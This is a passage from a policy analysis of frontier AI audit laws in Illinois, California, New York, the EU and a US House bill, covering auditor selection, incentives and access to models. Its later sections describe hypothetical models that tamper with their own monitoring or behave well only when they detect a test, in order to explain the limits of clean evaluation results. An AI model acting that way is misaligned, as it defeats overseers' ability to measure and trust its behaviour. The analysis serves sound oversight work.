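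Still, compliance has advantages as a legal standard. Two competent auditors will usually reach the same answer, a court can check it, and the company knows in advance what it has to do. An adequacy assessor has far more discretion, especially when the statute's only guidance is that a model's benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risks. To address this, the FRONTIER Act combines the two checks and has officials set minimum contents for every large developer's framework.

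That structure is sensible but has a gap. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the compliance auditor examines whether the developer has followed its own framework, but the required report need not cover whether the framework meets the official minimum. Verifiers would probably notice a deficient framework at a very large developer. At other large developers, someone on the Under Secretary's staff would have to read the published copy and spot the problem. One added sentence in the bill could require the auditor to check the framework against the official minimum as well.

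### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly went further in one respect by having the auditor check compliance with the act's whole section on frameworks and transparency, not just with the framework.

The section covers only catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes dangerous information that is already available elsewhere. An auditor would not look at discrimination, privacy or a chatbot's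 effect on children.

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters. They include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of third parties to assess risk, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from using models inside the company. The auditor checks that the developer has written, published and followed this document and reviews it at least once a year. The other duties in the section are also within the audit:

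- **Transparency reports:** before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
- **Internal use:** every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it communicates to the state, it must send the emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.
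- **Honest statements:** it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, though there is an exception for reasonable statements in good faith.

The compulsory audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection because they are in other sections of the act. The law firm Cooley describes the audit too broadly, as covering compliance with the whole act.

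The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough authority. This assessment is the part most likely to reveal problems that paperwork would not, such as a safety chief whom the product team can overrule. The report also lists the audit staff and any conflicts of interest, and describes the method and the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

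The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to post a summary and a redacted copy online and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

The duties begin at different times:

| Date | What begins |
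|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The act takes effect, including transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports and the rule against misleading statements. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework |
| 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, if that is later | Large developers must retain an auditor every year |
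| 1 January 2029 | The agency's first annual report is due |

The law firm Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the date the Illinois act takes effect, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) correctly puts the act's start in 2027 and the audit duty a year later. Section 99 of the statute puts the act into effect on 1 January 2027, and section 10 delays only the framework and the audit.

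Because the requirements are staggered, a large developer's transparency report in 2027 must summarise assessments carried out under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require the developer to have a framework. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires one.

More importantly, the act has no deadline for finishing an audit. From January 2028 a developer must retain an auditor each year, but the 30-day period starts only when the report arrives. If the first auditors need most of a year to work out their methods, the public might see nothing until 2029. A deadline for delivering the report would have prevented this.

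A developer can also satisfy the Illinois act by complying with a federal law or guidance document that the agency has designated as equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that takes this route but fails to meet them violates the Illinois act. The provision reduces duplicate work without letting a weaker federal disclosure rule replace the audit. A federal statute that overrode the whole state law would override this provision too.

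### Disclosure in California and New York

California and New York require large developers to publish much the same information as Illinois does, but neither state requires them to let anyone check it. California's requirement to publish a framework, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, is worded almost the same as Illinois's. All frontier developers in California must publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model, but only large ones must publish a framework. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to CalMatters.

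The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits, although some accounts say legislators kept a requirement for a single audit. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risk, and must disclose in each transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved. It could truthfully report that they were not involved at all. The accounts may differ because the bill did require auditors when it was first introduced, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

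New York also dropped a rule in the 2025 version of its law that prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That version also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It did not provide for routine outside checks on compliance, but the attorney general could have sued over a dangerous release even if the developer had followed its own protocol. Under the amended law, the attorney general can sue over missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and broken commitments, but not over a framework whose commitments are too weak.

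Disclosure has some value on its own. New York's legislators complain in the act's findings that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. A standard set of documents makes developers easier to compare. Journalists can notice when a company quietly drops a test, and employees can check what they see at work against what their employer has published. Disclosure is also inexpensive and doesn't depend on a supply of competent auditors. But outsiders still cannot tell whether a company ran the tests it describes, and neither can the attorney general until somebody complains.

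A bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would add a yearly outside check of whether developers follow their frameworks. The verifier would also examine whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements were consistent with the findings, and would publish the summary itself. On those points the bill is better than the Illinois act, which lets the developer write the version most people will read.

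### External evaluators under the EU code

The EU's code of practice asks for outside tests of the model, while Illinois requires an outside audit of the company. An Illinois developer can pass its audit even if no outsider has tested its models, and a developer that signed the EU code can satisfy the terms on external evaluation without anyone checking whether it follows the rest of its framework.

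Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A signatory can skip external evaluation if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules.

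The exception for comparable safety avoids repeating an expensive test for every minor update. But external evaluators are there partly to find out whether two models are comparably safe, so a developer that misjudges its new model could skip the check that would have exposed the mistake. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is harder to avoid, because a rule cannot create qualified evaluators. However, it makes the commitment weakest for the risks that the fewest people know how to test.

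Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company can show it complies with the AI Act by other means. The Act's duties are binding either way, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A non-signatory that used no outside evaluators would need to persuade the AI Office that its own testing was good enough.

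### Vague criteria and paperwork

All these texts contain words that an auditor will struggle to apply. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the auditing profession has no settled standards for frontier safety. The act does not define substantial compliance or a material deviation, and the frameworks contain many promises to act "where appropriate". A sceptic can reasonably predict that auditors who can't judge whether a precaution was appropriate will check only that a committee met to discuss it, and that companies will hold meetings to pass the audit. The audits would then raise prices or slow products without making anyone safer, and the public might trust the companies more because of them.

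The usual reply is that standards develop through use, and the history of financial auditing partly supports this. In 1938 investigators found that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented much of its inventory. Its auditors had not inspected the goods, because accepted practice did not require it. The profession changed its rules the following year. Financial auditing had begun without a complete theory, but this improvement came only after a large fraud, and AI auditing should not wait for a comparable failure to improve.

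Drafters can speed up the learning by requiring auditors to report what they could not check. Under the New York bill, the verifier would identify where a framework needs "additional clarity and detail" before anyone can properly assess compliance. If the verifier reported that "consider further safeguards" could not be tested, the company would have to fix the phrase or explain publicly why it had not. The state office responsible would also review its verification rules every year and update them where it found gaps, and the federal bill provides for a yearly review of the minimum requirements for frameworks. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be two years later.

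The reply is therefore convincing only where somebody collects the lessons and has the power to change the criteria. Illinois is weak on this point. Its auditors must recommend how a developer could comply better, but they need not identify promises too vague to audit. The agency receives redacted reports and can suggest amendments to the legislature, but the act gives it no power to write audit criteria. If the first reports in Illinois turn out to be a formality, correcting the problem will take either a new statute or auditors willing to demand more of the companies that pay them than the law requires.

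## Choosing, licensing and paying the auditors

In Illinois, companies will pay the auditors who examine them and can hire different ones the following year. Other laws and bills make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, to varying degrees, and a large experiment on Indian factories shows how much that dependence can matter.

### Four ways to appoint an auditor

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who receives the report |
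|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff test the model (CAISI) | The agency | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | The agency | The agency |
| Developer hires any qualified auditor (Illinois) | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, which passes on a redacted copy |
| Developer hires from a licensed pool (the FRONTIER Act's IVOs) | The developer, from an official list | The developer | The developer, though the agency can also revoke the licence | The agency and the developer together |
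| Government assigns the auditor | The agency | Developers, through a common fund or at a fixed fee | The agency | The agency |

Government testers have no clients to lose by failing a model, but they have other reasons to be lenient. CAISI needs a developer's consent to test its models, so it has to stay on reasonable terms with the company. An agency that has cleared a model may also be slow to admit that it missed something, and its staff answer to politicians who may want good news about a national champion.

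An auditor that the developer hires has a more direct conflict of interest, because a harsh report could lose it the client. Suppose a client brings an audit firm $4 million of profit a year and would normally stay for three more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of dismissal by 25 percentage points, it costs the firm $3 million on average. A soft report costs nothing unless somebody discovers it. The penalty for a soft report would therefore have to exceed $60 million to make honesty pay better if the chance of discovery is 5%, or $6 million if the chance is 50%. The law should not depend on auditors being honest against their financial interest, although many would be.

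A rule against tying the fee to the findings barely changes the auditor's incentives. Under such a rule, the developer pays the same fee this year whatever the auditor reports, but it still decides whether to hire the same firm next year.

Licensing raises the penalty for a bad audit, because an auditor that loses its licence loses all its clients. It also keeps out firms that are clearly unqualified. But developers can still choose the most lenient licensed auditor, and the threat of losing a licence has little effect if nobody checks the reports.

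When officials assign the auditor, the developer can no longer punish a harsh report by hiring a different auditor next time. But the officials could favour friends or send a hostile auditor to a company that has annoyed the government. Assigning auditors at random reduces that risk.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the fourth arrangement against the second in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat already required many polluting factories to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions for the state's pollution regulator.

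The economists worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half of them under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
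- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern consistent with auditors inventing numbers.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

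Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. This suggests that accurate reports helped because they reached a regulator with the power to act on them.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. Gujarat's regulator wrote random assignment into its rules in 2015.

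### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

The result about incentives should carry over fairly well to AI. An AI auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business is in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat. Its position may even be worse, because a firm with only three AI companies as clients can less easily afford to lose one than a firm that audits dozens of factories.

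The checking is harder to copy for AI audits that depend on judgment. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second auditor could also repeat the date checks in a compliance audit, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards against bioweapons are good enough. If officials paid assessors more for agreeing with a second opinion, assessors would learn to give the conventional answer, which would serve the public badly when the danger is new.

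Random assignment is also less effective in a tiny market. With five developers and three auditors, the same pairs soon meet again, and an auditor may hope to work for the developer in another role. A random draw could send a team of hacking specialists to a company whose main risk is biological. Each change of auditor also exposes a company's secrets to more outsiders, and the new team spends months learning its systems.

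Nobody will be able to evaluate the reform in the same way either. If five developers each have one audit a year and 30% of the reports are falsely favourable, there will be 1.5 false reports a year on average. Cutting the rate by 80%, as in Gujarat, would reduce this to 0.3, but it would take many years to distinguish the improvement from luck.

One advantage of a small market is that a regulator with five or ten reports a year could repeat part of every audit, whereas Gujarat's engineers could only check a sample. The cost of a second team would be trivial for companies that spend billions of dollars training models.

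### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives uses two of the four arrangements. For the yearly compliance audit, a large developer can hire any third party with demonstrated competence, provided neither has a financial interest in the other. For the adequacy assessment, the choice is limited to licensed IVOs.

The bill forbids developers from making the fee for a compliance audit depend on the results, but its section on IVOs has no such ban. The Under Secretary could add one through the conflict-of-interest rules that the bill requires, and the lead assessor must certify that the IVO has no conflicts as those rules define them. The omission is still strange, because IVOs need the protection more than compliance auditors do. An assessor deciding whether safeguards are adequate has far more room to please a client than an auditor comparing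 dates.

To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan that sets out its tests and metrics, how it will prescribe corrections and keep its methods up to date, who will do the work and which subcontractors it will use. The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences.

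Independence will be hard to define. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or have taken its research money. A strict rule would leave very few applicants, but a loose one would let former employees judge their old colleagues. The bill leaves the definition to the Under Secretary, along with rules on how IVOs must disclose their funding.

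Subcontracting eases the shortage. An IVO could hire a specialist laboratory for the biological part of an assessment, but the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report, and the laboratory would have to meet the same standards on qualifications and conflicts of interest. Subcontracting could also hide how small the market is. If four IVOs rely on the same biosecurity team, a developer that switches between them gets the same opinion on biological risk.

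Each IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. The report must describe any limits on the IVO's access and recommend corrections. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is enough, and the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must send a supplementary report to both the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days.

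The Under Secretary and the developer receive the finished report at the same time, but the developer may still influence its wording beforehand. Auditors in most fields show clients a draft so that the clients can correct factual errors, and the bill does not forbid this. If IVOs were required to keep the drafts and the developer's comments, officials could see what changed.

In June, Anthropic proposed a framework under which an evaluator would publish its own review of a developer's risk report, including any disagreement with the main claims and a judgement on the redactions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the framework in its analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The proposal does not address the hiring problem, because the developer would still engage the evaluator. But an evaluator whose name is on a public review has more to lose if the review later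 looks wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would allow something close to Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If five developers produced ten reports a year, the Under Secretary could pick two or three at random and have a different IVO repeat the main tests. However, the bill does not require the Under Secretary to use this power. It also does not say who would choose the second IVO, and letting the developer choose would defeat the purpose.

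The duty to hire an IVO begins for every very large developer a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. If only two IVOs existed by then, either would be almost impossible to punish, because revoking its licence would leave its clients unable to comply with the law. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with financial auditors. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four large accounting firms, and in 2005 prosecutors settled a tax-shelter case against KPMG, partly because they worried about leaving only three. GAO would at least warn Congress in its yearly report if there were so few IVOs.

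### Letting the government assign the auditor

Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Unlike the July version, the revision would allow the government to assign auditors, which moves the bill towards the fourth arrangement.

The effect of a power to assign auditors depends on details that the legal text will have to settle. The power has little effect if officials can use it only when a developer fails to hire an auditor, and much more if assignment is the normal procedure and the developer cannot dismiss its auditor. If each developer negotiates the fee with its assigned auditor, it can offer less for a thorough audit. In Gujarat, by contrast, the fee was fixed and came from a common pool.

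Congress once came close to adopting this idea for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. The banks that issue securities choose and pay the agencies that rate those securities. After the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a public board choose which agency gives complex securities their first rating. The Senate approved his amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010, but negotiators replaced it in the final Dodd–Frank Act with an instruction to study the matter. The Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system.

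### California's designated verifiers and registered auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. The first, S.B. 813, creates a class of independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch, designates the IVOs, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Assessment is voluntary. The law states that developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy a model in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

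The agency must publish its application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over problems such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the legislature, beginning at least 12 months after its designation. The first reports will probably come in 2029. They must cover the IVO's methods and any changes in its funding or governance that bear on its independence, but they do not have to include findings about any developer.

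Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the first version would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in July, would have created a commission to write minimum standards and "advanced safety" standards, with IVOs qualified to assess companies against the advanced safety standards. Legislators then dropped the commission and had the agency designate IVOs, although some summaries of the law still describe the commission.

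Dropping the presumption was probably right, because the presumption would have given developers a strong reason to buy a certificate, and to buy it from the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. But without the presumption or a legal duty, developers have few reasons to hire an IVO. Some might do so to reassure customers or insurers, though the companies with the weakest safeguards will presumably be the last to volunteer.

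The second law, A.B. 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The definition extends well beyond frontier models, but the law does not require anyone to have a covered audit.

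Registration is much weaker than a licence. An auditor gives the agency its contact details, any certifications, the standards it applies and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. The law requires audit teams to have the necessary skills, but the agency does not have to check this before registering an auditor. The audit report goes to the company, not the agency. If an auditor writes lenient reports, officials will probably find out only when an employee or someone else complains. They can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general.

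The independence rules are more detailed than the FRONTIER Act's. A registered auditor cannot examine its own earlier work for the client, or assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not discuss employment with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards. The current version drops that rule, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the client within days.

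Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it notifies the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Unlike AI auditors, accountants already have a working disciplinary system, but their profession's rules don't cover how to judge the quality of tests for whether an AI model can help someone make bioweapons.

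Registration fees may affect which auditors join the register. The state agency estimated that the July 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the estimate still held and 50 auditors registered, the agency would have to charge each of them $100,000 to $200,000 a year to recover the full cost. A large accounting firm could pay that easily, but a university group or a small non-profit could not, and some of the best specialists work in these smaller organizations.

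### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU has used licensed private examiners, called notified bodies, for decades. National authorities approve them to check products such as medical devices and lifts before sale. The manufacturer chooses a body from the approved list and pays it, as a developer would under the July FRONTIER Act.

The AI Act uses notified bodies for some "high-risk" AI systems, meaning systems whose use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including education, employment and law enforcement, providers check their own systems against the Act's requirements. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, a provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product follows the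 rules for that product, which often require an outside check.

Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models like those from OpenAI or Anthropic. A hospital's diagnostic system might need a certificate even though nobody has certified the language model inside it.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Delays in writing the technical standards were a major reason. If the standards for biometrics are still missing in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will not be able to assess themselves, and the notified bodies could face a queue.

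The Act usefully discourages providers from shopping for a lenient examiner. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others. The FRONTIER Act has no similar rules. A developer that disliked a draft from its IVO could hire another IVO, which might never learn why the first had left.

Notified bodies for medical devices can miss deliberate fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, although they did have to act on signs of a problem.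 An examiner that relies on prepared documents and scheduled visits can therefore comply with the law and still miss a deception, and so could an AI auditor who reads only the files a developer supplies.

### Regulatory markets and the risk of leniency

Some advocates of private verification want auditors to compete for developers' business. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the fullest case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a limit on a particular harm, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every company in the field must hire one of these regulators but can choose which.

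Hadfield and Clark argue that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough and struggle to hire people who could. Private regulators, they say, could raise money from investors, pay competitive salaries and profit from inventing better tests. Companies would prefer the regulator that achieved the required outcome with the least disruption, so competition would lower the cost of oversight without weakening it. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

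The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules follow much of this design. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored S.B. 813, praised the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes him calling for a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

Competition can also make inspectors more lenient when many customers want leniency, as it did in New York State's vehicle emissions tests, where drivers choose the testing station. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 private stations. Stations with more competitors passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

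New York regulated the price of a test, so stations had to compete on something else. Price will also matter little when frontier developers choose an assessor, because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI will hardly notice whether an assessment costs $5 million or $8 million. It will care a great deal about whether the assessor delays a launch.

Credit ratings are an even closer parallel, because the US government formally recognised the agencies whose ratings counted. This licensed pool did not prevent a disaster. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006.

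Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must judge private regulators by outcomes. But the outcomes that matter most here are rare. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and an IVO oversees three developers. On average, about 33 years would pass before one of them caused a catastrophe. If a careless IVO doubled the risk, the average would still be about 17 years, during which the IVO would build an excellent reputation.

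Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it verified do not achieve acceptable risk mitigation, even if nobody has been hurt. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the failure and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer did not carry out. This gives IVOs a strong incentive to report problems, perhaps too strong, because an IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness in each report, and officials would then have to work out which ones were serious.

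Losing its licence is also almost the only penalty an IVO could face. The bill makes it immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it assessed, except where a victim proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad means that no court will examine an assessment that was merely careless. The Under Secretary's staff would have to catch careless assessments themselves, and to do so they would need to be able to repeat at least part of an IVO's work. Yet the argument for private regulators is that governments lack people who can do that.

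Checking a few findings in each report would take a much smaller staff than assessing every developer from scratch, so the arrangement is not self-defeating. Officials could also change who the customer is. IVOs would still invent their own tests and compete for licences, but the Under Secretary would assign them to developers, pay them from a levy and give more work to those whose findings were confirmed when somebody else repeated the tests.

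## Giving auditors and officials access to models and records

Even an auditor the government has chosen and paid depends on what the developer lets it see. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act both entitle auditors to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for their work, but a developer and its auditor can easily disagree about what that includes. The access an auditor needs depends on what it is trying to find out.

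### Five levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can use | A question that needs this level |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that customers use | Does the model, as sold, refuse to help someone make a pathogen? |
| Interface with safeguards removed | The same model without its refusals and filters | How much could it help someone who got past the safeguards? |
| Model internals | The model's weights, its internal activity and its raw reasoning | Does the model have an ability that it does not show when asked? |
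| Training and incident records | Test logs, earlier versions, training data and monitoring alerts | Did the developer run its tests before release, and what has the model done in ordinary use? |
| Staff interviews | The people who built, tested and approved the model | Did anyone object to the release without putting it in writing? |

An auditor does not always need the levels in this order. A compliance auditor checking whether a test took place needs access to records and staff but has little use for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

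Developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, even through the public interface, so independent researchers can lose their accounts for running the most useful test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would give third-party evaluators legal protection for this kind of work.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for giving auditors more than the ability to prompt a model. An auditor who can only type prompts has to guess which ones will make the model misbehave. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly on a few examples. If the model then does well at a task it had seemed unable to do, it probably had most of the ability already. The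 paper also argues that auditors should see code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help them decide what to examine.

Each additional person with access to a model's weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection, without taking a copy away. This deals with most of the risk, but the auditor then works on equipment the developer controls.

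Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why even full access to a finished model leaves gaps. A model can do harm before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, says tests of the final version could not have caught the breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

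Access to records can also lead an outsider to disagree with a company about how its own rules apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with access only to the models could hardly have judged that, because the risk depends on how much AI is speeding up research inside the company.

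### What a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 tasks in which it could disable its own monitoring, and it never does. The evaluator has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

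*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system shows no failures in *n* test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*. The bound is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were exactly at the bound, one test in twenty would still show no failures by chance.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that carries out ten million such tasks a day would fail 10,000 of them, and an attacker who can try 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure.

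The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often untrue. If the 300 tasks are really 30 tasks, each reworded ten times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a task, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials and the bound rises to nearly 10%.

The bound applies only to the kind of task the evaluator sampled, so tests that differ from real use weaken the result further. For example, a model might behave well on ten-minute tasks but tamper with its monitoring in one out of five overnight tasks. If the test included no overnight tasks, the evaluator could not learn this from 3,000 clean runs, or even three million.

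A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it notices the test in 90% of 3,000 runs and always behaves well when it does. The evaluator can then use only the other 300 runs to estimate how often it misbehaves when it believes the task is real, so the upper bound on that rate is 1% rather than 0.1%. If it notices every time, the test provides no bound. An evaluator with access only to the public interface is unlikely to know which case applies.

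Deeper access helps auditors detect when a model suspects that it is being tested. Models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this suspicion sometimes appears in that text. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a model's written reasoning may leave things out, so a transcript with no mention of testing does not prove that the model was unaware of the test.

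Records of ordinary use also avoid the problem, because the model was doing real work, but someone has to spot the failures. If reviewers would notice only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean transcripts are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.2%, rather than 0.1%.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

All these calculations assume that the developer supplied the right model and a fair sample of records. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels address this assumption by requiring the auditor to check more for itself at higher levels. At the lowest level, a time-limited audit of a particular system, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements. The highest level requires continuous verification.

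An auditor who draws the 3,000 transcripts from the full log has a much better basis for the calculation than one who accepts a file of transcripts chosen by the developer. To detect deletions from the log, the auditor would have to compare it with something the developer cannot easily alter, such as a cloud provider's record of computing use. The auditor should also confirm that the model being tested is the one on sale, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' files.

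An auditor can therefore have deep access and still provide weak assurance. An auditor who spends months inside a company reading documents selected by its staff may learn a great deal without being able to rule out that the most damaging document was left out.

### Access and redaction in the FRONTIER Act

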